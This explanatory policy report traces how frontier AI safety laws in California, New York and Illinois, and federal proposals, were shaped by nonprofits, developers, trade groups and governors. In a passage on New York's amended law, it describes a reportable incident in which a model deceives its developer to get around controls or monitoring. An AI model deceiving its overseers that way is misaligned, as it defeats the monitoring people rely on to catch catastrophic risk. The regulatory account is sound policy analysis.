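After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier AI policy. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had three leaders: Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final report on June 17.

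The report did not endorse any bill. Under the slogan "trust but verify", it recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, that outsiders check their work, and that whistleblowers get stronger protection. At the time, SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. In July, Wiener announced that he was expanding it with provisions that drew on the report, according to a press release from Encode AI. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

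The Secure AI Project and its allies then used the report to defend the bill. In a letter printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they matched the bill's safety plans, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower rules to passages in the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations quoted the same report to argue that the bill was too broad and relied on the wrong thresholds. The governor had asked for the report and could hardly dismiss a bill that followed it, so both sides had good reason to claim its support.

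The bill's revenue threshold used a developer's figure and went against the academics' advice in the report. The working group had warned that the amount of computing used in training was an imperfect way to decide which developers to cover. The privacy committee responded by adding a revenue test of $100 million a year, a figure it credited to a transparency framework that Anthropic had published on July 7. But the working group had also advised against thresholds based on features of the developer, because small companies can build risky models.

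The same committee added annual audits from 2030, which the working group's advice did support, and approved the bill unanimously on July 16. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) noted that the committee acted despite renewed industry objections. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, had also questioned why only incidents with more than 100 casualties should count as catastrophic, and the threshold became 50. Some changes may therefore have come from legislators rather than from developers or nonprofits.

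### What legislators cut

Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents by late August. He and his colleagues narrowed the bill on August 29 and again by September 5. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 as it stood after the July committee hearing and as Newsom signed it. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

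| Provision | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Who sought the final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly | Yearly from 2030 | None | OpenAI reportedly opposed audits. **Record closed** on who got them removed |
| Revenue threshold | None, but the model had to cost over $100 million to train | $100 million a year | $500 million a year for the strictest duties | Anthropic's framework supplied the first figure. **Record closed** on the increase |
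| Reportable incidents | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, including theft of weights | Any unauthorized access to weights, among others | Access to weights only if it leads to death or injury; also some deception by models | Trade associations wanted a narrower definition. **Record closed** on the wording |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | **Record closed**. Trade associations called even $1 million excessive |
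| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees, and contractors, advisers and board members who deal with catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Companies, according to Encode; trade associations, in writing |

The cut in penalties from the July text to the signed law was smaller than it looks. The July text's $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly created a grave danger and had done so before. For a first violation of that kind, the July text allowed $1 million, the same as the signed law. Penalties fell more between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum was at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second.

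### Who asked for the cuts?

The privacy committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", and some of those concerns are documented. In July the trade associations complained that the definition of catastrophic risk covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. The signed law covers only single incidents. The associations also wanted the definition to exclude publicly available information and harms to which a model didn't materially contribute, and the final definition excludes both. They objected to the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power and instead required the state's technology department to make recommendations in an annual report.

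In each case the written request came before the change, though developers or the governor's office may have asked for the same things in private. The signed law protects only employees who blow the whistle, and so covers fewer whistleblowers than the associations proposed in their letter. They didn't want contractors to count as employees, but they suggested a separate term that would have protected both.

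When the San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, tried to find out more, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions," according to its article *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. His communications director said that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part. Anthropic had given "technical assistance," he said, and Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade association. When the newsroom requested legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld communications with Wiener and his staff. It relied on an exemption that allows but doesn't require legislators to withhold such records, according to the newsroom's *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of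 whistleblower protections*.

OpenAI's role is also unclear. It asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The signed law lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with federal rules instead, but only if those rules are at least as strict. This gave OpenAI some of what it wanted, but the condition makes the provision much less useful to a company hoping for weaker rules. Revanur said OpenAI was no longer formally opposed to SB 53 but was actively lobbying against it. During those weeks OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in connection with Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI called the subpoenas routine, while Revanur said they left Encode worried that its conversations with legislators would leak.

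Outside groups were defending the bill at the same time, with mixed success. Revanur's proudest claim is that Encode kept rules on models that developers use only internally, despite industry attempts to remove them. The trade associations were still objecting to those rules in September, which supports her account. But the July text would have made developers publish their assessments of internal risks, while the signed law has them send confidential summaries to the state, so the public mostly won't learn about these risks.

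The nonprofits also disagreed among themselves. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener over whistleblowers, and that Encode took their worries about trade secrets seriously. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy had backed the early draft but were unhappy with the result. According to the committee's analysis, employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, although the feared harm has to be very large. The Public Press is therefore a little too harsh when it reports that the law generally leaves workers unprotected until harm has occurred.

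### Did outside groups create the law while industry set its ceiling?

Much evidence supports the first half of this reading. Nonprofits sponsored both bills, and no frontier developer did. The legislature passed SB 1047 over objections from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments listen only to companies that build the technology. Revanur argues that SB 1047 also made SB 53 possible by building a coalition, preparing legislators and getting Newsom's attention. The order of events fits this argument, since Newsom set up the working group in response to SB 1047.

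However, "created" overstates the sponsors' influence on the contents. Revanur says the working group's recommendations became the "core bones" of SB 53, and Encode advertised in its press release that the bill would write into law commitments that the largest developers had already made voluntarily. The supporters also extended well beyond AI safety organizations, to the state's labor federation, children's advocates, the University of California, and academics such as Stuart Russell and Stanford's Clark Barrett, whom the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* quotes. The safety groups' strongest claim is that they influenced the agenda, since without them there would probably have been no SB 1047 and no working group after its veto.

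The second half, that industry set the ceiling, is plausible but less certain. All the changes in the table's last two columns favored developers, and the opposition had asked in writing for several of the legislators' other changes. But a bill also has to be acceptable to the governor, and his office took part in the talks. Revanur thinks SB 53 was probably the strongest bill Newsom would have signed at that time. If so, Newsom set the ceiling, and the industry's influence depended on how far it had persuaded him, which nobody outside his office can measure. The ceiling wasn't permanent either, because Illinois went on to require audits in 2026.

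### Did Anthropic's support make passage possible?

On September 8, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to endorse SB 53, three days after the last round of cuts and in the final week of the session. KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* (2025) called the endorsement a big win for Wiener that might help convince Newsom. The most obvious argument that it mattered is that SB 53 became law with Anthropic's full support, while SB 1047 had only its lukewarm approval and was vetoed. The endorsement also made it harder for trade associations to speak for the whole industry.

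But the comparison shows little, because any of several other changes could explain why the governor vetoed the first bill and signed the second. SB 53 had no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and far smaller penalties, and it followed a report that the governor had asked for. Revanur also mentions that more capable reasoning models had made Sacramento more anxious about AI.

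SB 53 doesn't seem to have needed the endorsement to pass. The privacy committee had approved a stronger version in July without it, and both houses had already passed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047. The final votes on SB 53 were 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. A late endorsement could have swayed some legislators, but it would have had to sway a great many to change the outcome.

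So if the endorsement changed the outcome, it did so by influencing Newsom. He had more than two weeks to consider it, and it may have given him the "industry cover" that Leicht describes, but no public evidence shows that he needed it. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices it already followed, so the bill would require little change from the company. Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further, and that SB 1047's required tests had been too rigid.

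Anthropic's larger contribution to SB 53 may have come in private, before it endorsed the bill. California records show that it spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). That lobbying could have been meant to defend the bill against other companies, to narrow it, or both. The purpose of Anthropic's "technical assistance" is just as unclear. It may have argued unsuccessfully for keeping the audits, in which case it did more for the bill than anyone can now prove. Or it may have helped to get them removed and endorsed the bill after getting the change it wanted. The correspondence that the legislature withheld might show which of these happened.

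## What changed when New York and Illinois followed California?

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill three months before California's did, but the governor then had most of it replaced with California's text. Illinois started from the same text in 2026 and added the independent audits that California had dropped. Democrats ran both New York and Illinois, and the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied against both states' bills.

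### What New York's legislature passed

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025. Both houses passed it on June 12, according to the legislative tracker Open States. The bill resembled the vetoed SB 1047 more than SB 53. The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. They had 72 hours to report any incident, such as the theft of model weights, that gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of such harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million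 for later ones.

The March text published by the New York State Senate included an audit requirement and whistleblower protections, but legislators removed both before passing the bill in June. Some later accounts instead attribute the removal to the governor's rewrite. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's guide, lists both provisions among the things the rewrite removed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also describes New York as passing an audit rule and then losing it. The successive versions of the bill don't show who asked for the removals. In New York, as in California, some of the strictest provisions disappeared before the governor had to decide on the bill.

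### How the governor reopened the bill

New York's legislature can hold a bill for months before delivering it to the governor, who then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or sign it on condition that its sponsors pass an act amending it the following year. These "chapter amendments" are negotiated privately, and since the alternative is a veto, the governor has most of the leverage.

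Governor Kathy Hochul received the RAISE Act on December 9, almost six months after it passed. That week she sent back a draft that replaced the bill's text with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes a source who said that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling."

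The sponsors won some concessions, and Hochul signed the original bill on December 19. In her signing memo, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Gounardes and Bores introduced the replacement text on January 8, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. If the sponsors had gone back on the deal, the stronger original would have taken effect, so they had some leverage after December. Gounardes's office seems to have regarded the second act as an obligation, and his spokesman said legislators who missed the deadline would not be doing their jobs.

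### Who wanted the rewrite?

The original bill had far more recorded support than opposition. Of 79 letters sent to legislators, 73 were in favor, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which also cites polls showing that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill. The supporting letters came from safety groups and independent experts, but also from startups and some venture capital firms. They may have helped the bill through the legislature, but the governor still replaced it.

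The opponents concentrated their efforts on the months when Hochul was deciding on the bill. The American Innovators Network spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025, some of it to warn voters by text message that the RAISE Act would destroy jobs. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology investors and executives, attacked Bores over the bill in his race for Congress. Hochul raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backed the super PAC, and from the president of Tech:NYC, the local industry group. The bill's supporters gave money too, and a fundraiser that Bores co-hosted in October brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's reelection. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

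The evidence of industry influence is better here than in most of the California record. AI companies had been asking for a bill closer to SB 53 before Hochul proposed one, and Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, reports that OpenAI pressed her directly to align New York's bill with California's. Gounardes said he felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

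Still, Hochul went further than at least one lobby wanted. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's and that Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences. She may have thought a copy of an existing law would be easier to defend, since President Trump announced that same week that he would sign an executive order against separate state AI rules. One source's "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared her. The group's attack ad appeared in the same week as her rewrite, probably too late to have prompted it, but the group had made its campaign against Bores public in November, so she knew that sponsoring such a bill could make a politician a target.

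### Checking the harshest account against the statute

The San Francisco Public Press has published the most detailed critical account of the rewrite, with a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Readers who wonder whether the grant influenced the reporting can check it against both versions of the law, which are public.

New York's replacement text, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company that has built a powerful model but doesn't yet sell much is exempt from them. The Public Press found that the provisions taken from California are about a 95% match for the original, though that figure covers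 only the borrowed passages.

Companies must report one of the four kinds of reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so the account's claim that they now have to report incidents only after harm has occurred is too strong. This kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It may be the most important of the four for people worried about losing control of AI. The other three require actual harm, including the theft of model weights, which counts only if it leads to death or injury.

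The Public Press also writes that Gounardes drafted his clause on stolen weights to avoid California's mistake. But that clause was in the March 2025 text, months before California legislators added the condition he objected to.

Hochul first proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does. The sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer has reason to believe an incident occurred, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. They also secured the higher fine for repeat violations, a requirement that developers describe their safety measures "in detail," and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

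The office could matter more than the deadline because it can require further reports and disclosures without another vote. The attorney general has also set up a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul now says New York could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office probably couldn't impose one by itself, since its power is to implement the act, which is mostly about transparency.

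| Provision | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
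| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protections | None | None | Yes |

### How Illinois got its audits

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported different AI bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability if their models contributed to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer needed a published safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card," according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for harm to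 children.

A month later both companies testified for a different bill, SB 315. State senator Mary Edly-Allen announced it on May 13, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 the following week (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The House passed it 110 to 0, according to the law firm Akerman. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

Most of SB 315 follows the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit, which was the subject of most of the argument. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. This objection was weak because the rule applies to companies with over $500 million in revenue, although Kudon also warned that fast-growing companies would soon reach that threshold. TechNet, the trade association that had negotiated over SB 53, objected that auditors would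 have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill on similar grounds. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor.

Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53 in California, argued for audits. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told legislators that three leading companies had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. He complained to WIRED that AI companies "grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

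Amendments then specified who may act as an auditor, what an audit must cover and how to protect trade secrets. They also delayed the requirement from 2027 to 2028, introduced fees and disclosure statements for large developers, and clarified that the bill creates no civil liability. Schweikert reports that Secure AI, Anthropic, the state emergency management agency and Senate Republicans all made requests or recommendations, but not who asked for which change. The rules on auditors address Curran's complaint, so Republicans probably wanted those. The delay helps developers, but the agency may have wanted more time too. Schweikert doesn't list OpenAI, which didn't get its liability shield, since a bill that creates no new liability still allows lawsuits under existing law.

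The audit rule seems to be older than these negotiations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an audit duty that begins 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, covers internal controls as well as compliance, and requires the company to keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Those details all appear in the RAISE Act as Gounardes introduced it, before New York legislators removed the audits. SB 1047 and an earlier version of SB 53 also included audits. The overlap suggests that Illinois legislators borrowed the provision. If so, bills that failed or were weakened in 2024 and 2025 still helped supporters of audits in 2026.

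Their gains are fairly modest. Auditors will check whether a company follows the law and its own published framework, not whether its models are safe. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that some frameworks say only that a company "may" consult outside experts, so an auditor can't find a violation whether or not the company consults them.

### What differed between the two states?

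It's hard to credit public support with saving audits in Illinois when 84% support didn't protect New York's RAISE Act. Legislators may have been more worried by 2026, after Anthropic had said its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. But greater worry could explain the passage of a transparency law just as well as the survival of the disputed audit provision.

The earlier laws changed the bargaining in different directions. Hochul used SB 53 to weaken a stronger bill in New York, while Illinois legislators started from the same provisions and argued about what to add. Kudon tried unsuccessfully to use the earlier laws as a limit in Illinois, saying that audits violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework."

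The developers' position is a more plausible explanation. In New York, OpenAI wanted the bill brought down to California's level, while in Illinois it accepted an audit requirement that neither earlier law contained. Two of the companies facing audits had testified for the Illinois bill, which made it hard for trade associations to call audits unworkable for frontier developers. This is some of the best evidence in the state record for the weak version of the seat-at-the-table claim, that a cooperative developer adds influence that outside groups lack. It doesn't support the strong version, because Secure AI helped shape the amendments alongside Anthropic, and an organization doesn't need a frontier model to argue for an audit.

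But the votes were so lopsided that the bill would probably have passed without either company, and the governor may have mattered more. Hochul rewrote a bill that both houses had passed, while Pritzker signed one that went beyond California's. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes him blaming federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests." Opponents also had less time in Illinois, where less than eight weeks passed between the bill's announcement and its signing. In New York, they had six months between the legislature's vote and the bill reaching Hochul alone. Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations, but if Hochul had governed Illinois, the audits might well have been removed, as New York's release ban was, whatever OpenAI said in committee.

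### Why developers back matching state laws

Because Congress hasn't passed a national law, OpenAI wants large states to pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism." *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common baseline. In Illinois, OpenAI argued that such a standard should focus on the most capable models and the worst harms, so that smaller companies could keep innovating. OpenAI also has an ordinary business reason to want a common standard, since one set of rules costs less to follow than several conflicting ones.

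Critics suspect that matching laws are also meant to keep stricter ones out. *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) described OpenAI as lobbying for laws that "the industry can live with." Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, told Bordelon that the plan had already succeeded in California and New York. His claim about California is generous, because OpenAI had, by Revanur's account, actively lobbied against SB 53 there. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from Engine, a group that represents startups, also notes that OpenAI had opposed similar efforts before it endorsed the Illinois bill.

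New York is the critics' best example. Lapowsky compares the rewrite to the technology industry's campaign for copycat privacy laws, but notes that a state's privacy law gives its residents rights they would otherwise lack, while large AI developers already had to follow California's SB 53. New York's version therefore added little except enforcement by a second attorney general. One of her sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill.

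According to Terms.Law, Anthropic's approach is closer to a ratchet, because it has backed bills that go further from one state to the next. In Massachusetts it supported a proposal to make leading companies hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. The Illinois law suits both strategies because it is close enough to the others for OpenAI to call it part of a common standard and strict enough to count as progress for Anthropic.

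So matching laws haven't yet kept the rules at California's level. Forkast reports that OpenAI has since endorsed further California bills, including one on AI-assisted biological threats. The critics' worry makes more sense at the federal level. In an op-ed addressing Congress, the White House and other states, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote that Illinois had produced a playbook for a "harmonized federal framework." If Congress wrote such a framework and overrode state law, Illinois would keep its audits only if the federal text included or exempted them.

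## How much have outside groups shaped federal policy in Washington?

The national framework that O'Leary describes doesn't exist yet. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and most federal policy on it has come from executive orders and voluntary agreements, which a later president can drop. Outside groups seem to have helped write one of those orders, and they helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws. In 2026 they changed the text of a House bill that hasn't become law.

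### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Probably no existing model had been trained with that much computation, so the requirement mainly applied to the next generation of models.

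That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, including these reporting requirements. Its sources were an AI researcher who knew how the order was developed and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. The recording is better evidence than most claims of influence rest on, because RAND's staff were talking to each other rather than to donors. They may still have exaggerated, and outsiders can't compare the drafts from before and after RAND advised on the order.

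RAND probably owed much of its access to people who had worked in government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, where Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist, had worked with him. Both men favored licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to work on advanced AI. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups started by eBay's founder. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it, according to an October 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final.

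Biden's order required reports, not licenses, so RAND got less than its researchers had argued for. The idea of requiring reports may not have come from RAND alone. In July 2023 the White House had gotten seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to commit voluntarily to testing models and sharing information about risks. Officials could have turned those commitments into a reporting rule without a think tank's help, although RAND may have supplied the details.

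President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. An outside group can influence an executive order by persuading a few officials, but it can lose what it gained when those officials leave. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted it. California legislators used the threshold in SB 1047, and the main House bill of 2026 uses it to define a frontier model.

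### Fellows in government offices

Outside groups also paid for staff inside the government. By the fall of 2023, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators who led on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing bill. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

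*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports objections from two critics. Tim Stretton of POGO saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Stretton argued that fellows should not draft bills that might benefit their backers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried more that the focus on extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the few companies able to comply.

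Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that neither the group nor its funders were motivated by money, and that rules on frontier models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz said he would give any returns from Anthropic to charity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program had no policy goals, did not screen for beliefs about long-term AI risk and did not choose which offices fellows joined. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document casts some doubt on his denial, because it said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. But the document also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

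Raji's worry about protecting incumbents applies much more to licensing than to the reporting rule Biden adopted. Stretton's point about conflicts of interest is harder to dismiss, but a fellow's presence in an office doesn't show what the fellow changed. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on a semiconductor law. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, which Congress never enacted.

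There is more evidence that outside groups influenced the policy agenda. After Alstott and others testified to a Senate panel about AI and biological weapons, Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." Few specialist groups were lobbying Congress at the time. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that the Center for AI Safety had only recently registered its first federal lobbyist, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was still advertising for staff.

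### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

By 2025 Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, and much of the industry wanted relief from state laws. A provision in the Republican budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. If it had passed, it would have blocked SB 53, which Newsom signed about three months later, and the later New York and Illinois laws.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, PBS reported. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had backed with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending seven figures on advertising in support of the ban. But the developers were not united. Anthropic and Microsoft had not mentioned preemption in their submissions on federal AI policy, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky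 Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against the ban in a *New York Times* essay, CryptoSlate reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. According to ARI's account (MacKenzie, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*), the group helped organize a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, helped collect over 25,000 petitions from voters, and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. ARI also acknowledged that governors, attorneys general and children's safety groups opposed the ban, which makes its account more believable.

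### Who got the ban removed?

The ban had a better chance of surviving than the lopsided vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats and independents needed four Republicans to reach a majority. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the ban's strongest opponents. If no other Republican had joined them, losing any one of the four would have left the ban in the bill.

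Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for laws on children's online safety, deceptive practices, and the use of a person's voice or likeness, according to CFO Dive. Blackburn backed out during the overnight session and joined the Democrats' amendment to remove the ban, as Andrews reported for IAPP. After that, the ban's supporters had little reason to keep voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

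So any explanation of the outcome has to account for Blackburn's role. The exceptions she negotiated for suggest the influence of child-safety groups and the music industry in her state, Tennessee, and none of them concerned catastrophic risk. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked congressional leaders to remove the provision, which gave senators in their party a reason to vote no. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, credits the populist right, especially the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis.

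The AI safety groups still did useful work. After Blackburn made her deal with Cruz, the deal's opponents had to explain quickly why the exceptions weren't good enough. The first opponents listed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* are a coalition of over 130 organizations, presumably the one ARI had helped build. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, was leading the effort to remove the provision, so the people running that effort were using the coalition's work.

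The ban would probably have failed even without AI safety groups, although that is less certain than the 99 votes against it suggest. The groups are better described as organizers of a broad opposition than as its cause. ARI's president, Brad Carson, seemed to understand what had won the votes, because he explained the defeat by pointing to laws that protected children, artists and consumers. The episode counts against the strong version of the seat-at-the-table claim, since several of the largest developers wanted preemption and didn't get it. But the governors and Bannon did more to defeat them than any nonprofit that works on frontier AI, and Anthropic, a frontier developer, also opposed the ban.

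### Preemption after the vote

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to preempt state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress left the language out of that year's defense bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

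Carson had said after the 2025 vote that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter." By 2026 the main preemption proposals in Congress included one. The defeat of the ban probably contributed, because it showed that Democrats and some Republicans wouldn't accept preemption without a replacement. But legislators had also become more worried about AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

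### How outside groups changed a House bill

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also opposed the draft because its preemption clause would stop states from passing even light rules on transparency and evaluation.

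Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covered fewer kinds of state law. A press release from Lori Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, says that the sponsors rewrote the bill in response to Public Knowledge's feedback and that the new clause answered the group's central concern. Legislators rarely identify an outside group as the reason for a specific change. Trahan had something to gain by flattering a new supporter, but the order of events fits her account, since the group objected in June and the sponsors narrowed the clause in July.

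AI safety groups took part in the same process. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, Nathan Calvin of Encode called the revised bill "meaningfully better," and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute said it incorporated much of the feedback on the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere so far.

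The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes a bill that is stricter than California's law. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, a requirement that California and New York dropped. They would have to report any unauthorized access to model weights, while California requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Fines for a violation could reach $1 million a day, compared with $1 million in total under California's law.

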